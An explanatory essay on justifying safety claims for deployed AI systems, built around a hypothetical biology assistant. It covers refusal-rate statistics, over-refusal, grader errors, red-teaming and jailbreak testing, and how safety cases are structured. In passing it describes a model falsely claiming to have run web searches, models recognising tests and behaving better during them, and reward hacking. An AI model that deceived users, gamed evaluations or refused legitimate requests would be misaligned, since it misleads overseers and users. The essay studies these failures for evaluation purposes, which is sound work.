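# What evidence justifies a claim that a deployed AI capability is safe

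## What a safety claim says and what it can rest on

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text to answer questions, write code and plan work. The same skill can help a student or someone preparing an attack, so a developer about to release a model has to explain why the public should accept the risk. The central part of that explanation is a safety claim, a statement that a given system, offered in a given way, keeps the risk of a named harm below a stated level.

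Developers often support a safety claim with a prohibited-content list and a refusal rate. The list gives the categories of request or output that their policy forbids, and the refusal rate is the share of test requests in a prohibited category that the system declines. Evaluators send the model harmful requests and check whether it refuses, offers something safer or produces material that could do damage, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

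A hypothetical company offers the public an AI assistant with strong laboratory-biology skills. It can plan experiments, correct protocols and work out why a cell culture died. The company announces that the assistant is safe because the company prohibits requests for help with biological weapons and the assistant refuses them.

### A model's capability and the system people use

A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it. People use the model as part of a larger system, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as an assembly of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators. The paper adds that a general-purpose model cannot produce a biological attack on its own, because the attack also requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to act on the model's output. The biology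 assistant has the same capability inside a supervised institute as on a free website, but the risk differs with the deployment context, which includes who can use the system and with which tools, permissions and safeguards.

A developer can apply a prohibited-content list at several points in that system. One is the usage policy, which makes the list part of the contract with users. Users agree not to ask for weapons help, for example, and the company may close the account of anyone who does. The policy does not block answers by itself, so enforcement depends on staff and programs that look for breaches, often after they have happened.

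Refusal training teaches the model to decline the prohibited requests on the list. The developer collects such requests, marks which replies are acceptable, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to decline. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the replies that human raters prefer. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat as a partial measure because jailbreaks (prompts that get round the training) remain possible.

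An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that runs in the software around the main model. It scores how closely each draft answer resembles prohibited content and blocks answers that score above a threshold. The company can lower the threshold without retraining anything, but the filter will then block more legitimate answers about biology.

Some of these measures no longer apply when someone downloads the model's weights. That person has no account to lose and need not run the filter, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025) called such guardrails trivial to remove from models with openly published weights. A refusal rate measured on the company's website therefore may not hold for downloaded copies.

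*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of safety. In "downstream" safety, engineers judge a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety concerns a general model apart from any application, for instance whether it will explain how to make bombs.

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask a safety question without specifying a context. They gave the example of biology, where most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns ordinary bioengineering, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all ordinary bioengineering questions. They also argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet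 and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. That is less reassuring when a model is good at helping with those steps, and by December 2025, Transformer reported, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop bioweapons.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the AI Snake Oil essay also says models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Both sides can be right about the biology assistant, because refusals in the model may lower the risk by an amount that depends on who is asking and what else that person has.

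### What a testable claim has to name

To be testable, a safety claim must name a harm, a deployment context, an acceptable level of risk and a period. "The assistant is safe" names none of these. If a poisoner used the assistant to make a toxin, the company could say it had meant only that the assistant was safe from being used to cause a pandemic. If thieves copied the weights, it could say it had meant the assistant on its website. If the assistant had made only a small difference to an attack, the company could say it had never promised zero risk, and if the attack came three years later, that it had meant the model as first released. Each reply would be fair, so no observation could refute the claim.

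*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what this looks like. In its imaginary example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff. The paper defines unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The conclusion lapses once the model has improved beyond a stated margin, so the period a claim covers can end with an event as well as a date. That margin includes a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and once it is exceeded the developer must make a new argument. The paper stresses that the sketch is only an illustration.

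The tolerable level of risk needs both a probability and a severity, because risk in safety engineering combines the two. People have to choose this level because testing can't determine it. Feakins and colleagues assign the choice to those with a stake in the outcome, including regulators, users and developers, who must decide how much residual risk (the risk that remains with all safeguards in place) they will tolerate. British regulators commonly ask for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges an operator to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the gain.

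In this form, the biology company's claim might read:

> For twelve months from release, the assistant will add less than 1 in 100,000 to the probability that someone carries out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. This holds while the assistant is open to anyone with a free account, can search the web but cannot order materials or operate equipment, and has its refusal training, output filter and account monitoring in working order.

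The words "will add" mean that the claim compares the world with the assistant to the world without it, where attackers still have search engines, textbooks and other models. The new wording also gives readers a figure they can dispute, which the old wording did not. Some will find 1 in 100,000 far too high; it is a hundred times as high as a limit of 1 in 10 million.

### Claim, evidence and argument

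The new sentence is precise, but it could still be false. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, write that demonstrating safety takes a precise claim, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The biology company's announcement had a vague claim and some evidence, but it connected them only with the word "because" and gave no argument.

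If the evidence is that the assistant refused 990 of 1,000 weapons requests, the company would still have to argue that an attacker's questions resemble the ones in the test, and that the assistant refuses a determined attacker as reliably as it refused the testers. It would also have to show that the answers an attacker can still obtain, including answers to permitted questions, would help too little to raise the probability by 1 in 100,000. Each step needs its own evidence. Any of them could fail even if the figure of 990 is accurate, and testing another thousand requests of the same kind would not fix that.

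Specialists also omit the reasoning that connects evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for arguing that an AI system is safe from a cybersecurity standpoint. The framework bases the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

### How much a result counts

A result supports a claim only so far as the result would be less likely if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write C for the claim and E for the result:

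odds of C after E = odds of C before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Here P(E | C) is the probability of getting the result if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, even an impressive-looking result doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

Suppose a reviewer initially gives the biology company's claim even odds of being true. She thinks that if it is true, the assistant has a 95% chance of passing the test, which means refusing at least 99% of the requests. The claim could also be false, perhaps because attackers can get what they need through innocent-looking laboratory questions. She gives the assistant an 80% chance of passing in that case, since it would still have had the same refusal training. The table compares this test with a more demanding one, again with invented numbers.

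| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reviewer's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses at least 99% of the requests | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Assistant refuses fewer than 99% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Skilled biologists spend two months seeking real help with an attack and get none | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% |

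Passing the refusal test raised her confidence by four percentage points, while a failure would have lowered it by thirty, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The company can't make up the difference by repeating the test. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from ten passes would give about 5.6 and bring her confidence to 85%, but this is valid only if the tests are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Ten sets of similar requests to the same model are far from independent.

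A year without an attack after release is even weaker evidence. If the assistant added 1 in 10,000 to the probability of an attack, ten times the permitted level, such a year would still be overwhelmingly likely. It would be only about 1.0001 times as likely if the added risk were exactly at the limit.

The reviewer's percentages are rough estimates, not measurements. Buhl and colleagues at AISI list how to quantify confidence in safety arguments as an open problem. The exercise is still useful because it makes her describe how the claim could be false and ask what the test would have shown in that case.

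### Two ways to justify a release

A developer who relies on a prohibited-content list argues that it forbids certain content and that the model refuses to produce it. The alternative is to argue that the risk is below a stated level and give reasons. A developer who sets out those reasons in full has written a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given deployment context. In their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and they insist that a safety case must concern outcomes. Meeting a standard or using the best available testing techniques can serve as evidence but cannot be the conclusion. Refusal rates can still appear in a safety case if the developer explains how they support the conclusion.

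The contrast is older than AI. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, compares two British factory laws of the 1960s. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act of 1961 required secure fencing for every dangerous part of a machine, but left employers to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Many people credited the detailed power-press rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents on those machines. Detailed rules can work well when a machine is familiar and can injure people in only a few ways, but a general-purpose assistant that talks to the whole public fits that description poorly.

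Safety cases grew out of goal-setting law. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues date the first adoption of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the consolidating *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. That Act requires operators to hold a licence, and the licence conditions require them to produce a safety case. According to guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, this requirement is in condition 23, which covers any operation that may affect safety.

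Other industries followed, often after disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident struck Seveso in Italy two years later. From 1984, British law required operators of major chemical sites to provide written safety reports. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 men in 1988, and the railways did so after fatal accidents in the same period. Defence and aviation also adopted the method. It has not always worked. Habli and colleagues cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, after which a review showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. They also concede that industries adopted the approach because it seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence of its value.

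Researchers began applying safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That year AISI made them a research agenda, and Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments and said the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues criticize this work for borrowing only part of the method. Its proponents argue from tests at release, whereas aircraft makers argue from design decisions made throughout development, with tests as one part of the case.

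OpenAI has since started with training rather than deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The guidelines did not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that, at each stage from training to public release, it asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It is unclear how rigorous those safety cases are. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

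## Checking a claim that rests on a list of prohibited content

The biology company wrote a policy listing prohibited requests for help with biological weapons. Its evaluators wrote 1,000 requests that would breach the policy and sent them to the assistant. A grader, which can be a person or another AI model, marked each answer as a refusal or a failure. The company counted 990 refusals and decided that the assistant was safe to release.

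That decision assumes that attackers' questions will resemble the test requests and that the answers they can still get will be of little help to them. It also assumes that the grader can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, that the assistant will behave after release as it did in the test, and that a refusal prevents harm and causes none.

### What OpenAI and Google measure

Large developers run more careful versions of this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the Astra model in September, includes results on Production Benchmarks, which are sets of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models were close to full marks on its earlier tests, and it built them around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The main score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which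 the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can pass without refusing, for instance by explaining how a poison affects the body but not how to make it.

Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic, because it chose hard cases, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in the product, to check the model's own behaviour. The scores are useful for comparing two models on the same hard cases, but they do not measure how often people get harmful answers from ChatGPT.

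Other figures come from deliberate attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gains like these depend partly on who wrote the attacks. Attacker models wrote the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

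Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, guidance for outside developers last updated in November 2024, starts from the application's content policies. It advises developers to write hostile queries for every policy and every use of the product, such as answering questions or summarising documents. Some queries request forbidden material openly, while others disguise the request with misspellings or a cover story. In Google's example, a self-described cave scientist needs a strong explosive for an excavation. The development team uses one set of tests to compare the model with its launch criteria. A separate group runs a second set at major milestones, restricts access to the questions and gives only general findings to the people training the model.

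Google warns that capable models soon score close to 99% on public safety benchmarks, which can then no longer measure progress. The biology company's 99% may therefore mean only that its test was too easy. Even on a hard test, a policy score measures how well a model follows the developer's rules. Someone still has to show that following those rules protects people from harm.

### Harms missing from the list

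When evaluators work from a list of prohibited content, they test only for what somebody thought to forbid. A list that covers biological weapons may not cover a user who wants to sell a fake vaccine. If it doesn't, the evaluation will have no test prompts for that case, and the score won't reflect any failures there.

Some misbehaviour is hard to foresee. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a fault that OpenAI researchers found by replaying real conversations and named "Calculator Hacking". GPT-5.1 had used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had run a web search. The deception was minor, but few people drawing up a list of prohibited content would have thought of it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, which reports on a later OpenAI publication, describes the same limitation in fixed tests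 generally, because they cover only known risks and selected environments.

The company should broaden its categories or add more where it finds gaps, but a longer list cannot remove the problem that AI Snake Oil pointed out with ordinary bioengineering questions. If the list permits those questions, the assistant can answer all of them and still score 100%, because the refusal rate doesn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

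### When a refusal is the wrong answer

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Building strong safety evaluations* in November 2026, with recommendations drawn from its own testing. The document states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. A refusal rate does not directly measure any of these.

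The gap is a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what its users say it measures. Anthropic's main example is suicide and self-harm. A model that declines every question on the subject would do well on a refusal test but leave a suicidal person without support or a route to human help. For a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Anthropic also mentions people who ask for the appropriate dose of a drug. They intend no harm, but a bad answer could injure them, and a refusal may leave them to guess.

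A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would refuse all 1,000 of the biology company's weapons requests, but it would also refuse a technician who asked how to clean up a spill. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a prohibited one. In sensitive fields such as biology, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate work while withholding operational details that could enable harm.

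Some developers already report both measures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests about suicide and self-harm that involved clear risk, and that it refused 0.075% of benign requests. OpenAI uses an automatic grader that gives one score for avoiding unsafe output and another for complying with harmless requests. Its Astra card reports that both scores improved, so the model did not become safer on the test simply by refusing more.

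Two rates are better than one, but they still count every failure equally. A vague remark about a pathogen and a complete, working protocol each add one failure to the total. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, the content of the ten answers that got through matters more than their number. The company should have biologists read those answers and should publish their judgement of how much each one would have helped an attacker, but not the answers themselves.

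### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The simplest way to test refusals is to send a model one message and grade its reply. According to Anthropic, people who extract harmful information from a model usually escalate gradually. A model that handles the first message well may therefore respond badly to the fifth. Kumari reports Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question seems harmless, and only the conversation as a whole suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to defraud.

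Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and talk to the model under test. Unlike a fixed script, the simulated user adapts each message to the model's last reply, so the conversation can go differently each time. The grader then judges the whole exchange and fails the model if it responded inappropriately at any point.

A test that requires a model to respond well at every turn of a conversation is much stricter than a single-message test. If a model had a 99% chance of responding well at each turn, independently of the others, it would complete a ten-turn conversation without a failure about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A developer who moves to multi-turn testing should therefore expect lower scores even if the model has not changed, so scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

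OpenAI has a similar test for self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also runs the same cases with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but a developer can combine only conversations on its own service. If an attacker asks the biology assistant about a failed culture and then asks a different company's model the next question, neither company has a suspicious conversation to grade.

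Simulated users may behave differently from real ones. A model playing a fraudster, for example, may give up sooner or write in a way no real fraudster would. In a separate set of criteria, Anthropic asks evaluators to be explicit about these differences and to check simulated behaviour against real use where they can. It also asks them to test the version of the product that the claim concerns. To measure the risk from a consumer chatbot, evaluators should test the chatbot itself rather than the model through the programming interface for developers, because the chatbot may have different instructions and safeguards.

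### Tests that a model can recognise

Even well-chosen prompts can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when tested. In OpenAI research reported by The Decoder, a model recognised standard safety tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time when asked whether it was being tested. A model that can recognise tests may have learned to be more careful during them. Its refusal rate in tests would then be weak evidence that it is safe in ordinary use.

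The researchers, led by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, proposed replaying real conversations instead. They took users' anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, and had the new model write the next reply. They could then count each kind of misbehaviour, predict how often it would occur after release, and check the prediction against real use. The study covered four GPT-5 series models, about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before it could see the data from after release.

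Where the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. OpenAI's researchers were assessing their own method, and predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on treating an improved score on standard tests as proof that a model will behave better after release.

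Replaying traffic is probably less useful for rare attacks. If one conversation in ten million came from someone planning a biological attack, a sample of 1.3 million would probably contain none. Evaluators can use replayed traffic to measure how often an assistant mishandles common situations, but they still have to invent test cases for rare and serious misuse.

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, causes another kind of mismatch. A model can score well because it has learned the questions, so the result shows little about how it handles new ones. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data, and Google advises keeping test data out of the training of both the model and its filters. Kumari also reports Anthropic's warning about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a passing score, for example when a grader rewards answers that only look compliant.

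Small choices in the test's design can change the result too. Ryan lists some that Anthropic identified, including whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and the order of the answer options. Evaluators can get a good score without making the model safer by trying several designs and publishing the most flattering result. Anthropic wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test it, and to document the set-up so that others can reproduce the result. It also distinguishes observing how a model behaves from showing that a particular change caused the behaviour. To credit its refusal training for the 990 refusals, the biology company has to run the same test on the model without that training.

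### Graders that make mistakes

Developers use AI models as graders because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations. Kumari reports that these graders may overlook harmful information, or favour longer responses or models from their own developer. A grader may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even when harmful instructions follow. In biology, grading also requires judging whether a protocol would work, and a grader may rate a confident but useless answer as more dangerous than a short, accurate one.

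Anthropic asks evaluators to compare the grader's marks with those of human experts, publish how often the two agree, consider grading with a different model from the one under test, and read a sample of conversations by hand. A high agreement rate can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If 2 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader marks every answer as safe, it agrees with the experts 99.8% of the time but misses both harmful answers. A better figure is the share of known harmful answers that the grader catches. To measure it, the company needs a collection of such answers, which it may have to produce by removing the model's safeguards under controlled conditions.

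The company could use that figure to correct its result. If the grader catches half of all harmful answers, the ten failures it found in the biology test suggest about twenty. A grader can also wrongly flag safe answers. If it did so 1% of the time, it would report about ten failures per 1,000 answers for a model that never failed. Having people check the flagged answers removes these false alarms, but it doesn't find the harmful answers the grader missed.

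### Harmful actions that contain no forbidden text

A content list applies most naturally to words, but many assistants can now also take actions. A command that deletes a company's customer records looks the same as one a technician might use to clear test data. Whether it does harm depends on which records it deletes and whether anyone authorised the deletion, and a filter cannot determine either by searching the command for prohibited phrases. OpenAI now has tests that grade a model's actions as well as its final response. The biology company's claim covers an assistant that cannot order materials. If the company later gives it a purchasing tool, an order for common laboratory supplies may breach no content rule even if the buyer intends harm, and the old refusal rate would not cover such orders.

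### What the percentages can show

Suppose that a test avoids all of these problems. An evaluator draws 2,000 prompts at random from a large pool, a perfect grader marks the answers, and there are no failures. The true failure rate for the pool, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^2000, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

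The bound is about 0.15%, so a perfect score is compatible with up to 1,500 failures in a million requests of the same kind. For any large test without failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. Lowering it to one in a million would therefore take about three million prompts with no failures.

The biology company had ten failures in 1,000 requests. If it drew those requests at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 5,000 to 18,000 failures per million such requests. If its next model has six failures in 1,000, the company might announce a 40% drop, but two equally safe models would differ by at least four failures more than a third of the time. Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can separate real improvements from noise.

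An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate in one area. If the evaluator spreads 2,000 prompts evenly over 50 combinations of policy and product use, each combination gets 40. Zero failures in 40 prompts leaves an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, so the assistant could fail one time in fifteen on weapons questions in one setting and still pass all 40 prompts.

The number of attempts matters as well, because a user who meets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

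1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A person typing by hand might need days to make 1,000 attempts, but a program could make them much faster unless the developer limits the rate of requests or closes the account. The table gives the chance of a single harmful answer, but some attacks, such as a biological one, would probably require many.

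These calculations assume that every prompt is drawn at random from the same pool, but attackers choose their prompts. Two assistants could both fail on 0.1% of test requests in different ways. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any prohibited prompt, because its output is partly random. The second always refuses 999 of every 1,000 prohibited prompts and always answers the other one. An attacker who sends the first assistant the same prompt 1,000 times has the 63% chance in the table of getting a harmful answer. Repeating a refused prompt never works on the second, but an attacker who finds the weak prompt succeeds every time, as does anyone he shares it with.

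Real attackers read the refusal, reword the request and try again, or start with a prompt that has already worked on a similar model. A random sample limits the average failure rate across the pool, but puts no useful limit on the failure rate for the worst prompt or for prompts nobody had thought of when the evaluators made the pool. The biology company's 1% could therefore greatly understate the failure rate for a skilled attacker, and greatly overstate it for the public, since hardly any ordinary users ask for weapons.

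OpenAI uses a test that is closer to a real attack, in which attacker models hold a conversation, study the replies and change their strategy. The tested model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, and OpenAI reports how the success rate changes as n grows. The result depends on how capable the attackers are, so it needs to be paired with a measure of the effort a determined person would need to defeat the safeguards. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI similarly cautions that what AI agents find when they search for violations depends on their methods, access and resources, and does not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

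### What lists are good for

Prohibited-content lists are still useful. A developer has to decide what its model should refuse before anyone can train or test it, and a written list makes that decision public. An outside auditor can far more easily check whether a model gives instructions for making nerve agents than whether it is "responsible". Users learn what they could lose their accounts for, and critics can point to a missing category.

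Lists are especially useful for catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. A developer can run the same prompts on each version. The prompts need not represent real attackers, because a sudden fall in the score is a warning whatever its cause. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of two GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

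Some prohibited outputs are harmful in themselves, such as a racist insult aimed at the user. Testers who count these outputs come close to counting the harm, without having to work out what someone might do with the material. With biological weapons, the harm comes much later, after a person has combined the answer with other knowledge and equipment.

A list may also be enough when little is at stake. If a furniture shop's chatbot that can only look up delivery times produces an offensive paragraph once in 1,000 provocations, the shop can apologise and change the filter. Answers that get past the model's refusals also matter less if the model knows too little to give useful help with anything dangerous, although the shop would need evidence of that. Neither reason applies to the biology company, which advertises its assistant's laboratory skill and must prevent harm that could kill thousands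 of people.

Critics of lists may be asking for tests that nobody knows how to build. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. A repeatable test with known flaws may well be preferable to an elaborate one that few people understand, so there is good reason to keep running refusal tests. However, the lack of better tests does not make refusal results stronger evidence about a biological attack. A developer without better evidence can limit who has access to the capability until it has some.

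Suppose the biology company ran its test as well as anyone could. It drew the requests at random from a set it had kept out of training, biologists checked every grade, and it recorded which version it tested and with which safeguards. Its 990 refusals would support this claim:

> We tested the September version of the assistant with its output filter switched off. It refused 990 of 1,000 requests, drawn at random from our set of direct, single-message requests for help with biological weapons. We estimate with 95% confidence that this version fails on 0.5% to 1.8% of requests like those in the set, when a user sends each request once and does not adapt it after a refusal.

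## Turning the claim into a safety case

The refusal test supports only a narrow claim about direct requests. The biology company wants to show that the assistant will add less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. To write a safety case, the company has to list the conditions that would together establish this larger claim and give its evidence for each.

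Two papers did much to establish how a developer of frontier AI might build a safety case, though neither is a finished case for a real product. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposed a series of steps modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system's parts could fail and trace the consequences. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) presented a detailed argument about cyberattacks.

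### Building the case step by step

The developer first defines the system and its context. Clymer and colleagues count people and procedures, such as the contractors who review flagged output, as part of the system. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer should say which later changes the case covers and which require a new one. The biology company would name the model version, the filter, the monitoring software and the staff who read its alerts. It would also decide in advance whether the case still holds if outside developers are allowed to fine-tune the assistant (train it further on their own data).

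The next step is to identify hazards. Feakins and colleagues use the international vocabulary, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. The assistant's skill at planning experiments is a hazard, while a terrorist obtaining a working protocol is a hazardous event. Goemans and colleagues describe each scenario by its attacker, method and target. In one biological scenario, a person with no laboratory training uses the assistant as a tutor. In another, a trained biologist needs help with a single step that keeps failing. Evidence about the first scenario may be of little use in assessing the second.

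Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers are inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is always a hazard, or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. The biology company has a similar problem, because an attack that killed 900 people would fall outside its claim. It needs a separate claim about smaller attacks, or readers may assume it has ruled those out too.

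The company then sets the acceptable level of risk. According to Buhl and colleagues, other industries commonly use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit needs no further work, and between them the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Illustrative limits for AI vary widely. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the system is deployed, whereas the sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an annual figure of 1 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times smaller.

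Goemans and colleagues declined to set a numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI. They worried that tying test scores to one would suggest false precision. The objection applies to the biology company, since none of its tests produces a result in units of 1 in 100,000. The company's number is still useful because reviewers can use it to judge how strong the rest of the case has to be. A developer can also set a comparative limit, as makers of self-driving cars do when they promise a car at least as safe as a human driver.

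Dividing the top claim into sub-claims makes it testable. Goemans and colleagues use two methods, decomposition and substitution, each of which needs a supporting statement they call a side-claim. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, for example one for each attack scenario. Its side-claim is that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to test with a claim about something similar that is easier to test, such as performance on a set of exercises. Its side-claim is that the substitute represents the real thing.

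Decomposition also requires the company to divide the permitted risk among the scenarios. If it names five scenarios and shows that each adds less than 1 in 100,000, the total could approach 5 in 100,000. To keep the total below 1 in 100,000, it could, for instance, allow each scenario less than 1 in 500,000.

For every sub-claim, the developer gives its evidence and the argument linking that evidence to the sub-claim. AISI expects a mixture of evidence, including experiments, mathematical reasoning, facts about the deployment and the organisation, and evidence that a well-motivated red team tried and failed to break the safeguards. A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Many developers also have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Buhl and colleagues allow a developer to build its case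 on this framework, but the developer must then explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

Finally, the company records its assumptions and defeaters. An assumption is something the case relies on without proof, such as the assistant having no way to order materials. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. One defeater for the refusal result is that the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would with an attacker. Once the company records this, a reviewer can ask what it did to rule it out.

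### Two ways to draw the argument

A full safety case can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

GSN has six building blocks. A goal is a statement the developer wants to establish, a strategy explains how the developer divides that goal, and a solution refers to the data or results at the bottom of the diagram. The other three hold the context, the assumptions and the justifications for particular choices. One kind of connector links a goal to whatever supports it, and another attaches background information. In the biology case, the top goal would be the claim about attacks, a strategy might read "argue over each way of getting help", and one solution would be the report on the 1,000 requests. GSN is well established in Britain. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence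 from 2014 that three-quarters of military aircraft there had a safety case that used it.

CAE has only claims, arguments and evidence. An argument explains why the evidence or sub-claims below it support the claim above. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. Their diagram includes assumptions as side-claims. The same biology case would have a claim about attacks, an argument that divides it into sub-claims, and the test report as evidence.

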